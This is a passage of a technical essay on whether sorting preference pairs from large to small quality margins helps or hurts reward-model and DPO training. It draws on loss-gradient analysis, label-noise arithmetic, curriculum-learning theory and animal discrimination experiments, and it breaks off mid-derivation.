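# Ordering preference pairs by margin size when training reward models and policies

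## Preference pairs, margins and the question of order

Large language models first learn to predict text. Developers then adjust them so that their answers suit users, and much of this adjustment relies on comparisons. A person or another AI model reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair, with the better response labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels are relative. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need not be correct, and that both responses may be right or both wrong.

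A preference pair's margin is the difference in quality between its two answers. It is large when a good answer is paired with a bad one and small when the two are nearly equal. Developers usually shuffle their pairs before training, but they could also sort them from large margins to small, so that the model sees easy cases before hard ones. Machine-learning researchers call such an ordering a curriculum. It might help the model learn fine distinctions, but it might also leave the model relying on a crude cue, such as length, that was good enough for the large-margin pairs it saw first.

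### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers train models on preference pairs in two ways. In the older method, they first train a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a numerical score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that earn higher scores. The policy is the model that users eventually talk to.

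To learn scores from comparisons, developers need an assumption that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927 for judgements such as which of two objects feels heavier. In both models, judges split almost evenly between two items with similar scores.

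Write $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as that gap shrinks and then reverses. The difference inside the brackets is the predicted margin, which also sets the size of the correction that each pair causes. The formula omits the labelled margin, which is how much better the annotators thought the chosen response was. Lambert reports that most developers discard it and keep only the direction of the preference. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an extra term that requires a wider score difference for pairs with a wider labelled margin, but Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing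 gains. Sorting the pairs is another way to let the labelled margin affect training, without changing the loss.

The second route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of the reinforcement-learning step, which is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is normally the model as it stood before preference training, and a constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy $\pi$ takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a factor $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

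$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

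Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat r_\theta$ is its implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if the policy gives it more probability than the reference does. DPO therefore has a predicted margin too, and the question of order also arises for it.

### Ways of measuring a margin

To sort pairs, a developer needs a number for each, and researchers have used several. The simplest is the rating gap, where annotators or a judge model rate each response separately and the margin is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply this to UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from language models. In about half of the pairs, the ratings differ by less than one point, so any rule for handling small margins affects much of the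 data. Annotators can also grade the comparison itself, as they did for Llama 2, where they marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

Preference pairs can be ordered by rank gap, the number of places between two responses in a ranking, instead of by the difference in their ratings. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) do this in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. They rank four responses to each prompt by GPT-4's ratings or by human ones, then run DPO in three rounds: best against worst, best against third, and best against second. Within a prompt, the rounds therefore go from the widest rating gap to the narrowest, but this order may not hold across prompts. If all four responses to one prompt are good, the best and worst may be only half a point apart and still be used in the first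 round, while the best and second-best responses to another prompt, four points apart, are not used until the last.

Annotators' confidence is a third measure, and the score gap from an outside reward model is a fourth. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a dataset of summaries whose annotators had rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The score gap from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rose with human confidence, and they used this to justify replacing human judgement with the gap. That seems reasonable for sorting pairs into broad groups, but even with a correlation across one dataset, many individual pairs could be put in the wrong group.

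The last measure is the margin predicted by the model being trained, which *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses to measure difficulty. When DPO begins, the policy and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and all pairs tie. To get around this, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use the policy's average log-probability per token instead. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, first train a small model on a random sample of the pairs and use that model to compute the margins.

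These measures can rank the same pairs differently, partly because a rating gap describes two responses, while a predicted margin describes what one model has learned about them so far. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between outside and implicit margins on UltraFeedback, and some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative outside one. Implicit margins from two models of different sizes in the same family agreed well, so random error in the implicit margins does not fully explain the weak correlation. Outside margins also depend on which reward model is used. The pairs with the widest gap under one were often near-ties under another that performed about as well on a public benchmark.

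One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows how sorting by margin size can fail. The prompt gives the plot of a film, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and tells the model to reply "No answer" if the text does not contain the answer. The text does not contain it, but the outside reward model scored the response "Impis" at 11.2 and the correct refusal at 5.0, a margin of 6.2 in favour of the wrong response. The policy's own margin was 5.5 in favour of the refusal. Anyone sorting by the size of either margin would treat this as an easy pair and show it to the model early, with the wrong response labelled as preferred.

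### Four responses and three orders

Suppose a prompt asks why bread goes stale, and annotators rate four responses, which form six pairs. Response A, which is accurate and 120 words long, gets 9. B gets 8 because it is accurate but padded to 180 words. C gets 6 for 90 vague words, and D gets 2 for a single wrong sentence.

| Pair (chosen, rejected) | Rating gap | Rank gap | Is the chosen response longer? |
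|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| B, D | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C, D | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| B, C | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | No |

Sorting by rating gap gives the easy-to-hard order AD, BD, CD, AC, BC, AB and the hard-to-easy order AB, BC, AC, CD, BD, AD. A shuffled order might be BC, AD, AB, CD, BD, AC. Sorting by rank gap would move AC ahead of CD in the easy-to-hard order, because C and D are neighbours in the ranking even though their ratings differ by four points.

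The final column shows why order might matter. The rule "prefer the longer response" gets five of the six pairs right and fails only on the pair with the narrowest margin. In easy-to-hard order, a model trains on the five pairs that fit the rule before the one that breaks it. It probably sees that last pair only once, because developers usually train reward models for a single pass through the data. In real datasets, unlike this invented one, length will sometimes mislead on wide margins as well.

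Sorting by margin also complicates experiments because it scatters the pairs from one prompt across batches. Lambert describes the usual practice as keeping those pairs in the same batch, because scattering them makes the reward model overfit. If the shuffled baseline keeps each prompt's pairs together and the sorted run does not, the two runs differ in how they group pairs as well as in margin order.

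### Two hypotheses and what they predict

The optimistic hypothesis is that a model learns the right dimension from easy pairs. In the pair AD, the difference in accuracy is large and should be easy to pick up, and a model that has learned to respond to accuracy can then use it to compare A and B. Pattnaik and colleagues reason similarly when they propose that responses far apart in quality give the model clearer signals to learn from. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals transfer along a continuum. If the hypothesis holds, a model trained in easy-to-hard order should beat one trained on the same pairs in shuffled order on new pairs with small margins.

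The pessimistic hypothesis, lock-in, is that the model learns to use length because length alone separates most of the easy pairs, and the hard pairs then come too late or too weakly to undo it. If so, easy-to-hard training should do worse than shuffled order on new small-margin pairs. The gap should be largest where the longer response is worse, as with A and B, and it could vanish or even reverse where the longer response is better. A test set that mixes both kinds of pair could therefore hide the damage. Accuracy on large-margin pairs does little to distinguish the hypotheses, since it should be high under both.

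RM-Bench, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, already splits its pairs by the direction of a cue. It starts from pairs of detailed responses with Markdown formatting. A language model rewrites each response in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short, and the benchmark then pairs every style of the chosen response with every style of the rejected one. Of the nine combinations, three favour the chosen response in length or formatting, three are level, and three favour the rejected response. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the first group and badly on the last. RM-Bench calls these groups easy, normal and hard, but the names refer to the direction of the cue, not the size of the margin. To separate the two hypotheses, an experimenter would need small-margin pairs split in this way.

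The labels on those pairs would have to be reliable, and reliable labels are hard to get. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better" but only 55.3% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure", where guessing would give 50%. Both model errors and unreliable labels contribute to the low agreement on close pairs, since annotators also agree with each other less on them. On a test made up of such pairs, no training order could show much of an advantage.

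### Why an average win rate cannot decide the matter

Most studies of preference training report a win rate. Lin and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's on 1,000 prompts, and reported the share the trained policy won. A win rate is a sensible measure of whether training improved the policy overall, but it does not show which distinctions the policy or its reward model learned.

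Any average over pairs of different margins has this weakness. Imagine a test set that is half large-margin and half small-margin pairs. A model that scores 95% on the first half and 55% on the second averages 75%, and so does a model that scores 85% and 65%. Only the first result fits the lock-in story. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between two variants of DPO, one of which classifies more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones than the other.

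A developer might reply that the average matters most. *Llama 2* takes roughly this view and says that accuracy on clearly different responses is the most important for improving the policy. That may be right while a policy's responses still vary widely in quality. But Lin and colleagues observe that two responses sampled from the same model often differ only subtly, and a reward model has to score such responses during reinforcement learning.

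The win rate may also fail to reveal lock-in on length. The judge is normally a language model, and Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 have a known bias towards longer responses. A policy that had locked in on length would write longer responses, so its win rate could rise under the pessimistic hypothesis as well as the optimistic one.

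## What the loss function does with large and small margins

### The pull of a single pair

Sorting pairs changes training only through the corrections that the pairs cause, one after another, and the loss fixes the size of each correction. Write $z = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$ for the predicted margin, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(z)$. The derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, and the chain rule gives

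$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log \sigma(z)\big] = -\frac{\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)}{\sigma(z)} = -\sigma(-z)$$

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_r)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ scales the pair's update in that direction and equals the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite preference.

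| Predicted margin $z$ | Model's probability for the recorded preference | Weight $\sigma(-z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Two pairs with the same predicted margin therefore get the same weight, even if annotators found one choice obvious and the other close.

The DPO gradient contains the same factor, multiplied by $\beta$. Lambert describes it as a weight that rises when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly. *LSC-DPO* (2026) calls it the learning signal and notes that it typically falls during training as predicted margins grow. Because the DPO loss constrains only the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, the chosen response can become less likely during training, which is called likelihood displacement.

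The quality gap can still affect training through the bracket, because two responses that differ a lot in quality usually differ a lot in their features too, which makes the bracket larger. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) proves a similar result for DPO. Its upper limit on how far the weights can move in a given number of steps is higher when the preferred and rejected responses are easier to tell apart. In its measurements on five behaviours, the final layer moved faster for the more distinguishable ones. Easy pairs should therefore move a model quickly at first and contribute little once their predicted margins are wide.

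### How often a small margin carries the wrong label

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same sigmoid gives the rate of label noise. If the better response's true score is higher by $g$, a judge picks the worse one with probability $\sigma(-g) = 1/(1+e^{g})$. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses this formula for the hardest case in its simulations, which is comparing two neighbours in a ranking.

Many datasets instead derive their labels from separate ratings, so the error rate depends on how precise the ratings are. Suppose each rating equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The probability that the difference between the two errors reverses the true gap $g$, making the label wrong, is $\Phi(-g/(s\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

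| True gap $g$ | Reversed under Bradley–Terry | Reversed with ratings, $s = 1$ | Reversed with ratings, $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 44% | 39% |
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | under 0.01% |

The columns use different units, since a Bradley–Terry score is not a rating point, but they show the same pattern. More precise ratings, or averages of several, reduce noise in the middle row far more than in the top one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, argues that direct comparison is often more reliable than rating, because a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be sure which of two responses is better. It also warns that labels become noisy and expensive when the responses in a pair are too similar.

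A second problem with sorting by rating margin is that the rating errors that can reverse a label also affect its margin, so a wide labelled margin tends to overstate the true gap. If true gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2, and each rating's error is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a labelled margin of 3 corresponds to a true gap of 2 on average, and about 4% of such pairs have the wrong label. Errors are not independent when a judge model always overrates a certain kind of answer, and it can then produce wrong labels with very wide margins, as the outside reward model did with the Zulu soldiers.

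Reversed labels do not by themselves mislead a reward model under Bradley–Terry. Measure $z$ in favour of the truly better response. With probability $\sigma(g)$ the label is right and pulls $z$ up with weight $\sigma(-z)$, and otherwise it pulls $z$ down with weight $\sigma(z)$. The average pull is

$$\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-z) - \sigma(-g)\,\sigma(z) = \sigma(g) - \sigma(z)$$

which is zero exactly when the predicted margin equals the true gap. The trouble is the number of labels this takes. Telling a 55–45 split from an even one, at two standard errors, takes about 400 labels, while a gap of 1 needs about 20. Preference datasets often have a single label per pair, so a reward model can learn fine distinctions only by pooling many similar pairs.

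In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of the 300,000 training labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model differed from the noiseless labels. This is the rate expected if every pair had a gap of about 0.7. The scaling trend derived in the paper still appeared with these labels, though under its theory noisy data need more comparisons to show the trend.

Sorting pairs from easy to hard therefore also roughly sorts them from clean to noisy. A gain over shuffled order could come entirely from training on the noisy pairs later.

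### A reward model with two features

We can check the lock-in hypothesis by hand on a reward model with only two features, length and accuracy. Its score is $r = w_L \cdot \text{length} + w_A \cdot \text{accuracy}$, and the bracket in the update is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. In every easy pair, the better response is two units longer and one unit more accurate, a difference of (2, 1). In every hard pair, the better response is one unit shorter and one unit more accurate, a difference of (−1, 1). Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1.

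Training on easy pairs alone increases the length weight twice as fast as the accuracy weight, because every update is a multiple of (2, 1). After about 300 steps, the weights are (2, 1). An easy pair now has a predicted margin of 5 and a gradient weight of 0.007, so training on more of them would barely change the weights. A hard pair has a predicted margin of −2 + 1 = −1, so the model scores the wrong response higher. These results so far match the pessimistic hypothesis.

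But the hard pair's gradient weight is 0.73, more than a hundred times that of an easy pair. Each hard pair lowers the length weight and raises the accuracy weight by the same amount. After eight hard pairs, both weights are about 1.5 and the model ranks hard pairs correctly. It still ranks easy pairs correctly, by a margin of 4.5. Whenever a model misranks a correctly labelled pair, the predicted margin is negative, so the gradient weight is above one half.

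The error would hardly arise if the data had equal numbers of easy and hard pairs in shuffled order. All pairs start with a weight of one half, so one easy and one hard pair together push in the direction (1, 2), and accuracy leads length from the start. With nine easy pairs for every hard one, the combined direction is (17, 10), and length leads at first. A shortage of hard pairs can therefore cause the same error even when the pairs are shuffled.

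### Why repeated training washes out the order

If a developer kept cycling through the same pairs, the order would eventually stop mattering in this model. Its loss is convex, so early training can't leave the weights stuck in a poor local minimum. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) prove this in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* for a linear classifier trained on a repeating cycle of tasks, with a fixed number of gradient steps per task and a small enough learning rate. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, the trained weights converge from any starting point to the joint max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size. If no weights classify every example correctly, training converges to the single minimum of the combined loss.

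In the two-feature example, the max-margin direction is (0, 1), which uses accuracy alone and gives both kinds of pair a margin of 1. Turning the weights towards length would shrink the hard pairs' margin, and turning them away from it would shrink the easy pairs' margin. With enough cycles, the length weight would become negligible next to the accuracy weight, whichever pairs came first.

The number of steps required could be very large. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Srebro and Soudry, 2018) shows that the direction approaches its limit at a rate of $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the remaining error means squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. For a reward model trained in a single pass, the theorem therefore gives the direction in which training is heading but does little to predict where a real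 run stops.

Training in separate stages removes the effect of order in a different way. In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) consider a learner that trains to convergence on one slice of the data, then on the next. With a convex loss and ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the final weights depend only on the last slice. The two-feature model would finish with weights proportional to (−1, 1) and would misrank the easy pairs. This is the reverse of lock-in, because the model loses the coarse distinctions it learned earlier.

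### What lock-in needs besides easy pairs first

A coarse heuristic lasts only if something stops hard pairs from correcting it. The simplest possibility is that training ends too soon. In the example, a model that saw only five hard pairs after the easy ones would finish with the wrong ranking.

A falling learning rate has the same effect, and most training runs use one. The learning rate multiplies each example's gradient, so it acts as an implicit weight on that example (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*). If it falls linearly to zero, the last fifth of the data gets 4% of the total step size. Luo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text sorted from low to high quality. Sorting clearly beat shuffling at a constant learning rate, but the advantage shrank under standard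 decay schedules, and shrank further when the decay was longer or went lower. Their standard schedule reduced the rate 300-fold. At the lowest rate in such a schedule, the correction that took eight steps in the two-feature example would take about 2,400.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that the best order can reverse depending on the learning rate schedule. It reports over 250 runs that varied when a fixed amount of mathematical text entered training. With a learning rate that decayed throughout, mixing the text in early gave the lower final loss on that kind of text. With a constant rate, saving it all for the end was better. The best combinations kept the rate high after the new text arrived and lowered it only over the last 10–40% of the remaining steps. Both studies concern text prediction, so they don't measure how large the effect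 is for preference pairs. The effect should still apply to any gradient training, because the learning rate multiplies each gradient. If an experiment finds no benefit from easy-to-hard order under a decaying learning rate, that result therefore partly reflects the learning rate.

Noise also slows the correction. If the true gap of the hard pairs is 0.2, the average pull at a predicted margin of −1 is 0.55 − 0.27 = 0.28 instead of 0.73, and it drops to 0.05 as the margin approaches zero. The correction then takes about 36 steps instead of eight, though the number in any one run depends a good deal on chance.

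Scarcity may also affect which rule a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression, where a more complex rule is worth using only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the rule's own length. The theory predicts that networks use simple shortcuts when data are few and move to complex features as the amount of data grows, and networks on a partly synthetic benchmark did so. On this account, if the longer response is worse in only a handful of pairs, treating those pairs as exceptions would give a shorter total description than explaining them with a better rule.

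Another possible cause is an anchor, a penalty for moving away from earlier weights. Suppose the two-feature model reaches (2, 1) on easy pairs, and the loss on hard pairs then includes the term $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert w - (2,1)\rVert^2$. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the hard pairs stay misranked permanently if $\kappa$ is above 1. A weak anchor does much less harm. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) proves that, in the limit of a vanishing anchor, each stage moves the weights the shortest distance that gives every new example a margin of at least 1. Easy-to-hard order then takes the two-feature model to (0.4, 0.2) and then to (−0.2, 0.8), while hard-to-easy order ends at (0.1, 0.8). Both orders end with both kinds of pair ranked correctly, but easy-to-hard training produces the *lower* length weight.

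DPO penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, but the usual reference predates training on the easy pairs, so the penalty does not preserve what the policy learned from them. If a developer trains in rounds and makes the latest policy the new reference each time, the penalty pulls towards the policy that came out of the easy round. All implicit rewards also return to zero at the start of each round, so a hard pair that the policy has learned to misrank starts with a weight of one half instead of the larger weight its error would otherwise give it.

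### Features that the network has stopped learning

Correction may be harder in a deep network than in the linear example, where the accuracy feature is always present and only needs a weight. Suppose the accuracy weight is a product $uv$ of two weights in successive layers. The gradient for $u$ contains the factor $v$, and vice versa. If both are 0.01, a hard pair with a gradient weight of 0.73 raises the product by about 0.000015, compared with 0.073 in the linear model. The correction is 5,000 times smaller, even though the pair's gradient weight is the same. The growth compounds, so recovery would be slow but possible, though a short run could end before it happens.

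A related effect is called gradient starvation. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect for the logistic loss by saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under simplifying assumptions: the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters, the task has two classes, and two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled. The cause is the weight from the first table. Once a strong feature classifies an example confidently, that example's gradient almost vanishes, and the network learns little else from it. At weights of (2, 1), length supplies 4 of the 5 points of an easy pair's predicted margin, and the network learns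 little more about accuracy from that pair.

The experiments in *Gradient Starvation* show how large the damage can be. In one, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. Colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images, and random label noise limited the best possible accuracy to 75%. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs (spectral decoupling) raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The penalised network had learned colour just as well, but it was less confident about it and had also learned shape, which could then outweigh colour. The researchers tuned all the methods on the test images, so the test figures are probably too high. In a second experiment, on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, standard training gave 94.6% accuracy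 overall but only 40.4% on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%.

These networks neglected a useful feature even though the data wasn't sorted, so starvation is also a risk in shuffled training. It affects examples the network already gets right using the strong feature. In a hard pair where the longer response is worse, relying on length instead raises the pair's gradient weight. The starvation argument is therefore strongest where such pairs are rare, or where the neglected feature has become so weak that even a high gradient weight does little to strengthen it.

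Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to testing that second possibility directly in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They argue that dimensions a network discards early are hard to recover, because they produce almost no activation and so almost no gradient. They trained small two-layer networks, starting from weights near zero, to sort eight items into two classes. A rule based on one feature classified six of the items correctly, and the other two were exceptions. They varied the order of the items but kept the number of exposures to each item the same. When exceptions became gradually more common, 51.4% of the networks ended up following the rule and its exceptions, against 41.3% in shuffled order and 29.2% when exceptions came first. The share that learned only the rule was 19.4%, 39.7% and 58.3% respectively. The three orders ranked the same way for people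 given the same sequences.

So in a setting chosen for its bias towards simple rules, showing the simple rule first *reduced* reliance on it. The training conditions fit the arithmetic of the two-feature model, since exceptions made up half of the last block, their labels were always right, and the learning rate did not decay. Training on sorted preference pairs often lacks the last two conditions. However, a reward model starts as a pretrained language model with many features already in place, so a dead feature is probably less likely than in a network trained from near zero.

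### What theory says in favour of easy examples first

Lock-in needs special conditions, but whether easy-to-hard order helps is a separate question. *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall and Amir, 2018) distinguishes an example's global difficulty, which is its loss under the best possible model, from its local difficulty, which is its loss under the current one. Global difficulty roughly corresponds to a labelled margin and local difficulty to a predicted margin. For linear regression, Weinshall and Amir measure progress as the expected fall in squared distance to the best weights after one step. An example of global difficulty $\Psi$ lowers that progress by an amount proportional to $\eta^2\Psi^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so globally easy examples give faster progress, most noticeably when the learning rate is high. Among examples of equal global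 difficulty, the ones that the current model gets most wrong give faster progress, provided the steps are small. They prove similar results for a classification loss. In both cases, order affects only the speed of training, because it doesn't change the best weights.

Applied to preference pairs, this would favour those with a large labelled margin and a small or negative predicted margin. A developer who selected pairs by predicted margin alone would also collect mislabelled pairs, which are hard for any good model.

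Saglietti and colleagues go further and calculate whole learning curves. A "teacher" network labels random inputs using only half of the input features, and a single-layer "student" learns the labels without knowing which half matters. An example is easy if the irrelevant features do not vary and hard if they vary a lot. When the student saw each example once and the researchers had tuned its settings, easy-to-hard order worked best, followed by shuffled order and then hard-to-easy order. Easy-to-hard order mostly sped up learning and had little effect on final accuracy. The benefit also depended on the settings, and with large initial weights hard-to-easy order worked best. For training to convergence in stages, where order alone has no effect, they added an anchor between the stages. Easy-to-hard training then reached clearly higher final accuracy than training on everything at once, as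 long as only a small fraction of the features was relevant.

An anchor therefore helps in Saglietti and colleagues' model but can cause lock-in in the two-feature one. Their easy examples contain no irrelevant variation, so a student cannot learn a false cue from them that the anchor would then preserve. In preference data, the irrelevant feature often agrees with the label on easy pairs. The theory supports the optimistic hypothesis, but only under an assumption that rules out the pessimistic one.

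Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, compute the best possible order for the same kind of model instead of comparing fixed orders. At a constant learning rate, the best schedule was easy, then hard, then easy again. Hard-to-easy order brought the student's relevant weights closer in direction to the teacher's, while easy-to-hard order kept the weights on irrelevant features smaller. The mixed schedule balanced these two aims. With strong weight decay, which suppresses the irrelevant weights anyway, hard-to-easy order was best. When they optimised the learning rate together with the order, easy-to-hard was best in every setting they considered, and the ideal learning rate dropped sharply when the hard examples began. A convolutional network classifying cluttered images also did best with the easy-hard-easy schedule. *Curriculum Learning as Transport*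 (2026) likewise reports that the same easy-to-hard path can help or hurt depending on how quickly training moves along it.

Luo and colleagues advise keeping the learning rate high for late data, which seems to contradict that sharp drop, but their late data are the cleanest in the set, whereas Mignacco and Mori's are the most cluttered. Small-margin pairs resemble both because they carry the information about fine distinctions and also most of the label noise. A high learning rate at the end would let these pairs correct a coarse heuristic faster, but their wrong labels would also move the model more. Which effect is larger depends on how noisy the pairs are, which has to be measured for each dataset.

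## Animal experiments on easy and hard discriminations since 1952

Small-margin preference pairs are difficult because their responses are nearly alike and their labels are often wrong. Discrimination experiments on animals involve only the first difficulty. The experimenter decides which of two stimuli brings food, so the feedback is always right, however similar the stimuli are. If animals still learn a hard discrimination faster after practice on an easy one, the gain can't come from postponing noisy examples.

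### Pavlov's dogs and Lawrence's rats

The earliest examples come from Pavlov's *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927). A dog received food after a white circle and nothing after a light grey one, and the experimenter measured whether it salivated to both. The grey was number 10 on a scale of 50 shades from white to black. After 75 presentations of the grey circle, the dog showed no sign of telling the two apart. The experimenter then switched to a much darker grey, number 35, which the dog quickly distinguished from white, and worked back through numbers 25 and 15. The dog then distinguished number 10 from white, after only 20 presentations of the four greys in total. A second dog failed to tell a circle from a nearly circular ellipse in 70 presentations, then succeeded after 18 more that began with flatter ellipses. The first stage usually took the most presentations. In another series with ellipses,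 the dog needed 24 for the flattest one and three for each of the next two.

Both dogs had faced the hard problem at least 70 times before the easier ones began, and that practice may have helped. Pavlov had no control dog that continued with the hard problem.

Staged training could also fail. Pavlov describes a dog that learned to tell a circle from a series of ever rounder ellipses, until it reached one whose axes were in the ratio 9:8. The dog showed some sign of telling this ellipse from the circle, but with repetition it lost that ability and all the coarser discriminations too. The experimenter retrained the dog, starting from the flattest ellipse, and the same thing happened when the 9:8 ellipse returned. This is the opposite of lock-in, because training on the hard examples destroyed what the dog had learned from the easy ones, even though the feedback was always correct.

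In 1952, Douglas Lawrence's *The Transfer of a Discrimination Along a Continuum* added the control group that earlier experiments had lacked. His rats had to choose between two goal boxes painted in similar greys, only one of which held food. One group trained on these greys from the start. Another began with two greys that differed more in brightness, then switched to the similar ones. Both groups had the same number of trials, so the second had less practice on the hard problem, yet it performed better on it. This became known as transfer along a continuum, or the easy-to-hard effect. By 1970, researchers had also reported it in pigeons and octopuses, and for area, shape and pitch as well as brightness.

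Lawrence's control group never saw the easy greys, whereas a developer who shuffles preference pairs still trains on the large-margin ones. The result shows that some easy practice helped more than the same amount of hard practice. No group received the same mixture of trials in random order, so the experiment doesn't show that the easy practice has to come first. Nearly all the later animal experiments have the same design, so they support including easy examples more directly than they support sorting them.

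### Three explanations of the transfer

Lawrence himself explained the result in terms of attention. Walker (1970), in *Changes in Irrelevant Cues and Transfer Along the Auditory Intensity Continuum*, describes his explanation as a two-stage model. An animal must first pick out the relevant dimension, such as brightness, from everything else it can perceive, including position, smell and texture, before it can learn which value on that dimension brings food. A wide difference in brightness makes the dimension stand out, so the animal completes the first stage sooner. When the greys are then made more similar, the animal is already attending to brightness.

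The rival explanation, which Frank Logan developed in 1966 from rats' learning of sound frequencies, does not involve attention. Rewarding a stimulus makes the animal more likely to respond to it and, to a lesser degree, to nearby stimuli on the same dimension. Withholding reward makes responding less likely, and this effect spreads in the same way. The animal chooses according to the sum of the two effects.

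A small calculation shows how this produces the effect. Place the hard pair at −1 and +1 on some dimension, with food on the positive side, and let training at one point affect another at distance $d$ by $K(d) = e^{-d^2/2w^2}$. After one unit of training on a pair at $-a$ and $+a$, the difference in response strength between the two hard stimuli is

$$D(a) = 2\,[K(a-1) - K(a+1)]$$

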